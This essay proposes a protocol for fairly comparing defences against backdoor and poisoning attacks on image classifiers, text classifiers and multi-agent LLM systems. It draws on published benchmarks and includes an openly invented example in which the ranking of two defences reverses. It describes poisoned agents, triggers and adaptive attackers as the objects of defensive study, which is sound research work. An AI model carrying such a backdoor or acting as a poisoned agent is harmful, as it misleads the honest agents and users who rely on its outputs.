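In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences in each setting, and they varied the dataset, the network and the poisoning rate. They list three possible inputs for a defence: the backdoored model, some clean examples and the poisoned dataset. Four defences based on fine-tuning receive clean examples equal to 5% of the training set. For CIFAR-10, this is 2,500 images, or 250 for each of the ten classes. If the same share applies to Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, the defence receives 5,000 images but only 25 per class. The same percentage can therefore give a defence far fewer clean examples per class on one dataset than on another.

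BackdoorBench's five poisoning rates run from 0.1% to 10%, so its main grid doesn't include an unpoisoned model. It also offers a combined score, the defence effectiveness rate:

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) ÷ 2

where a rise in either counts as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. Suppose another defence ruins a ten-class model, so that attack success falls from 95% to 0% and accuracy from 93% to 10%. It scores (0.95 − 0.83 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.56, which is better than doing nothing.

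The guidelines in Abad and colleagues' review are mostly about how to run the experiments. They ask researchers to:

- choose varied models, datasets and attacks, instead of many similar ones
- use default settings for every defence, or tune them all with equal effort
- report running time and the effect on an unpoisoned model
- repeat each run and report the average and standard deviation
- always include an adaptive attacker
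- report results against a public list of baselines, which the field would have to agree on and maintain

They also advise comparing a defence with others that have similar threat models or aims. Their own experiments had no single threat model because each defence kept its own assumptions. They assume that every defender has a clean held-out set, but they do not state its size in their description of the experiments.

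For systems of agents, Yang and colleagues describe a defence in five parts:

- **Path:** the route to harm that the defence has to block, such as poisoned messages that persuade honest agents
- **Observation:** what the defence has access to, such as messages, links or internal states
- **Intervention:** what the defence can change, and when
- **Trust:** what has to remain honest for the defence to work, such as the program that counts the votes
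- **Recovery:** what the defence can still repair after an attack gets through, such as a false entry in shared memory

This description shows differences that a results table can hide, such as whether a defence acts before or after the other agents read a message. However, it has no obvious place for a detector's training data, so two detectors could have the same five entries even if one trained on clean dialogues and the other on labelled attacks.

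Some evaluations don't even give the exact number of agents. Only 18 of the 44 works in Yang and colleagues' audit did. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether three poisoned agents are a small minority or nearly half the group.

### Three ways to handle different priors

One option is to give every defence the same information. Any difference in the results then comes from how the methods use it, which is what a researcher studying algorithms wants to know. But this isn't always possible, because some methods need specific information. G-Safeguard can't train without attack labels, and LATTE can't run without access to internal states.

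Using a method outside its intended setting can also change its results a great deal. ONION, STRIP and RAP are meant to screen the inputs of a finished model. To compare them with defences that clean training data, Cui and colleagues also used them to filter or edit the training set. The table gives the attack success rate for both uses in a classifier that labels film reviews by sentiment.

| Defence and where it acts | Rare-word trigger | Fixed-sentence trigger | Sentence-structure trigger |
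|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 86.1% |
| ONION, training data | 29.9% | 49.8% | 89.3% |
| ONION, inputs | 20.5% | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| STRIP, training data | 99.8% | 28.6% | 88.7% |
| STRIP, inputs | 94.1% | 97.5% | 86.4% |
| RAP, training data | 90.8% | 27.2% | 93.4% |
| RAP, inputs | 91.0% | 45.9% | 31.6% |
| Perfect removal from training data | 12.3% | 15.4% | 32.5% |

STRIP was nearly useless against the fixed-sentence attack when it screened inputs, but worked fairly well as a filter for training data. RAP stopped most sentence-structure attacks only when it screened inputs, but in that role it rejected so many harmless reviews that accuracy without any attack fell from 91.1% to 45.7%. As a filter for training data, it left accuracy at 91.9%. A comparison that tested all three methods in only one setting would therefore have judged some of them on their worst use.

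The last row, which is helpful in any comparison, gives the result of removing every poisoned example and keeping every clean one. A defender could do this only with complete knowledge of the attack. Attack success still doesn't reach zero, probably because an unpoisoned model would also misclassify some triggered reviews. ONION reduces attack success from 100% to 29.9%, which is about 80% of the reduction that perfect removal would achieve.

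Alternatively, each defence can keep its own priors. This suits someone who is choosing a defence and can supply whatever the method needs. It also lets every method run as its developers intended. However, the results then combine the effect of the algorithm with the effect of the information it was given. Xiao and colleagues' table of priors shows that the information differed, but not by how many points each prior changed the results.

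A compromise is to compare only defences with similar priors, as Abad and colleagues advise. This works if enough similar defences exist. BackdoorBench's 32 defences fall into seven groups when sorted by their three listed inputs. The largest group has 16 defences, which need a backdoored model and clean examples, and the other six have between one and five each. Even the largest group combines 12 methods that act on a finished model with four that screen its inputs.

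With finer categories, a defence may have no others to be compared with. Abad and colleagues sorted 16 defences by training stage, by what the defence inspects, and by whether it works during live use, and 14 of the 15 categories had only one member. They had deliberately picked defences from different categories, so the categories would have more members if the full literature were included. The problem is harder to avoid in work on agents. The five defences that Xiao and colleagues compared all have different priors, so each would be the only member of its class.

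Letting each method keep its own priors is probably the best starting point because it excludes none of them. Researchers can then vary this prior information and measure how much the result depends on it.

### Declaring the priors

None of these five sources combines a full statement of priors with tests that vary them. The protocol below is a proposal based on their recommendations and on the problems found in earlier comparisons, and is not an established standard.

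A fair comparison begins with a declaration form that researchers fill in for each defence before running it. Much of the form comes from what Abad and colleagues recorded for each paper in their survey, including what the defender knows about the model and the trigger, which data and extra models the defender has, and whether the defender can retrain the model. Yang and colleagues' five parts add timing, trust and recovery. Researchers also record amounts and sources on the form, because "needs clean data" could mean 100 images or 5,000. The last column shows how the form would look for LATTE in Xiao and colleagues' main tests.

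| Entry | What to state | LATTE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Amount, source, who checked it, how closely it matches the test | 100 dialogues per question set, from the same tasks and communication set-up |
| Attack labels | Kinds of attack and number of examples | None |
| Attacker count or poisoning rate | Exact, upper limit, estimate or not used, and the source of the number | Not used |
| Trigger or target | Anything the defender knows about either | None |
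| Outside models | Exact version, job and number of calls | None |
| Access | Messages, outputs, weights or internal states, and for which agents | Internal states at five layers, for every agent |
| Intervention | What the defence changes, and when | Withholds a response just before the others receive it; removes the agent after a second high score |
| Trusted parts | What the attacker can't alter | The coordinator, the question and the counting of votes |
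| Recovery | What the defence can undo | Ends a quarantine after a normal score, but can't undo the effect of a response that others have read |
| Settings | The rule for choosing them, the data used and the number of attempts | Threshold at the 99.9% quantile of clean scores |

Researchers should write "none" or "not used" where applicable, so that readers don't take a missing entry to mean that the defence requires little. Access to internal states needs its own entry, which Xiao and colleagues' table of priors lacked.

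### Giving and withholding each prior

The form records what information a defence received, but not how much that information affected its performance. Researchers can measure this by running each defence with the correct information, without it, and with realistic errors in it.

| Prior | Correct | Withheld | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Examples the defender has verified | Examples picked from the suspect data | Verified examples mixed with 1% poison |
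| Attack labels | Examples of the attack in the test | Normal examples only | Examples of a different attack |
| Attacker count | The true number | A threshold or an estimate | One too low, then one too high |
| External judge | The judge the developers used | Detection and isolation only | A judge with the same backdoor as the agents |

The importance of a prior to a particular defence is then

value of the prior = result with correct information − result without it

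where a higher result is better, such as the share of right answers under attack. If the defence can't run without the prior, the table should state this instead of giving a score of zero. Researchers also need to decide in advance what will replace the missing information. Otherwise they could choose a poor substitute for a rival and make it look more dependent on its prior than it is.

Defences that normally work without a prior should also be allowed to use it. For example, a few labelled attacks could help tune BlindGuard's noise strength. If BlindGuard then matched G-Safeguard, much of the original gap between them would have come from the labels rather than the design.

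Testing every combination of four priors with three versions each would take 3⁴ = 81 runs per defence, which is too many. Starting with all priors correct and changing one at a time takes 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 runs, and a run with all priors withheld makes ten. Yang and colleagues likewise recommend changing one factor at a time while keeping the same security goal and definition of success. This approach misses some problems, because a defence may cope with a wrong attacker count or with contaminated dialogues but not with both.

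### Controlling for everything else

A defence can also have advantages that don't depend on the declared priors. Researchers should choose settings on one group of attacks, give every defence the same number of attempts, and measure results on attacks outside that group, as the effects of tuning suggest.

A fair comparison also requires tests at several poisoning rates, because a higher rate doesn't always make defence harder. Against one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that the 500 examples isolated by Anti-Backdoor Learning were all clean at a 5% poisoning rate and all poisoned at 10%. Testing only one of these rates would have made the isolation step look either useless or perfect.

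In the no-attack condition, evaluators need to measure both how the defence affects an unpoisoned model and how an unpoisoned model responds to the trigger without the defence. The second measurement is needed because the trigger may change the meaning of the text. In Cui and colleagues' sentiment tests, the attack success rate was around 20% even when none of the training data was poisoned, so a defence that leaves the rate at 20% on such a test may have removed the whole backdoor.

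An adaptive attacker should know everything on the declaration form. Pang and colleagues found that most defences were ineffective against adaptive attacks, but that combining complementary ones, such as a model inspector and an input filter, made them much more robust. A combined defence has the priors of all its parts, so its form should list them all. Pang and colleagues also found that training a backdoor out of a model can create new weaknesses. Researchers should therefore attack a repaired model again instead of checking only the old trigger.

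Each condition needs repeated runs, and running time should be measured on the same hardware with and without the defence, for both poisoned and unpoisoned models. Abad and colleagues found that some defences ran faster on unpoisoned models and others ran slower, possibly because the slower ones carried out extra checks when they found nothing unusual. For agents, Yang and colleagues recommend recording the model, the execution settings, the state of the environment and the version of whatever checks the result, which gives other researchers a reasonable chance of repeating the run.

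### An example where the ranking reverses

The figures in this example are invented. Three of the eight agents are poisoned, and two defences act before the agents exchange any messages. Both defences receive a value that is supposed to be the number of attackers.

Defence A ranks the agents perfectly and isolates exactly as many as the number it receives. Defence B isolates every agent whose score is above a threshold, and uses the number only to raise or lower that threshold slightly. The share of questions the system answers correctly is

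right answers = 94% − 15 points × poisoned agents left − 3 points × honest agents isolated

Without a defence, three poisoned agents remain and the system is right 49% of the time. In the "estimated" condition, a separate program estimates the number of poisoned agents. Its estimate is one in 20% of runs, two in 30%, three in 40% and four in 10%. With these estimates, Defence A leaves an average of 0.7 poisoned agents in place and isolates 0.1 honest ones, so the system is right 94 − 10.5 − 0.3 = 83.2% of the time.

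| Number supplied (invented figures) | A: poisoned left, honest isolated | A: right answers | B: poisoned left, honest isolated | B: right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 3 | 0, 0 | 94% | 0.2, 0.1 | 91% |
| Estimated: 1 to 4 | 0.7, 0.1 | 83% | 0.3, 0.1 | 89% |
| Wrong: 1 | 2, 0 | 64% | 0.4, 0 | 88% |
| Wrong: 5 | 0, 2 | 88% | 0.1, 0.4 | 91% |
| No attack, but number is 3 | 0, 3 | 85% | 0, 0.1 | 94% |

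A paper that tested both defences with only the correct number would recommend Defence A. Defence B does better in every other row, by 3 to 24 points. Using the correct number instead of an estimate improves A's result by about 11 points but B's by only 1.5.

A defender could use these figures to work out how reliable an estimate has to be. Suppose the estimate is always either correct or one too low. A's result falls by 15 points when the estimate is too low. If B stays at about 91%, A is the better choice only when the estimate is correct in more than about 78% of runs.

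The grid also shows which part of A to improve. A's detector is better than B's because it ranks the agents without error, and all of A's losses come from the rule that decides how many agents to isolate. A researcher could keep A's scores and replace that rule with a threshold. A table with one row per defence would not have shown this possibility.

The size of the test also matters. If each defence answered 100 separate questions, the 95% range for A's three-point lead would run from about −4 to 10 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. B's 24-point lead with the wrong number would be clear even with only 100 questions.

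### What it costs and what a small group could keep

The successful runs in Abad and colleagues' review averaged almost 90 minutes, for a total of more than 170 days. With preparation and failed attempts, the study used a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Some runs on ImageNet-1K stopped at a time limit of 10 or 24 hours, and others failed because they needed over 300 gigabytes of memory. Repeating all the successful runs under ten information conditions would take more than 1,700 days. Few groups could get that much computing time, and researchers would probably ignore a protocol that required it.

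A much smaller study could compare three defences on one modest dataset, using three test attacks and a no-attack condition. One prior would be correct, withheld or wrong, and each combination would be run three times. This takes 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 runs, or about a week at the same average time per run. The actual time could differ a lot, because the average covers everything from MNIST to ImageNet-1K.

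With agents, most of the cost comes from generating the models' responses. Testing two defences under the five conditions in the invented example, with 100 questions, three repeats and up to 24 responses per question, would take up to 72,000 responses. That may be manageable with a small open-weight model but expensive with a large commercial one.

Saved results can reduce the work. BackdoorBench offers its poisoned datasets and backdoored models for download, so a group testing a repair doesn't have to train the poisoned models itself. If a detector scores training examples, researchers can save the scores and calculate how many poisoned examples they would catch at each removal budget. They need to retrain the model only to measure attack success. Saved results help less with agents, because isolating an agent early changes what the others read and write, so each condition needs a new conversation.

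Abad and colleagues' public list of baselines would save even more work, since researchers wouldn't have to rerun older defences for every paper. The list would have to store a declaration form with each result, because a group that gives its new method 250 clean images can't fairly compare it with an old result that used 2,500.

When resources are short, it makes sense to cut the number of datasets and similar attacks first. Three attacks can still be quite different, for example a visible patch, a slight warping of the image and a clean-label attack. The form is worth keeping because filling it in needs no computing, and so is the no-attack run, which is often more informative than another variation on BadNets. A small group should vary the prior that a real defender is least likely to have, usually the exact attacker count or labelled examples of the attack.

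Testing against an adaptive attacker is the hardest part to do with limited resources, because a good attack depends more on skill and time than on computing power. A group that can't make a serious attempt should say so and publish its code so that others can try.
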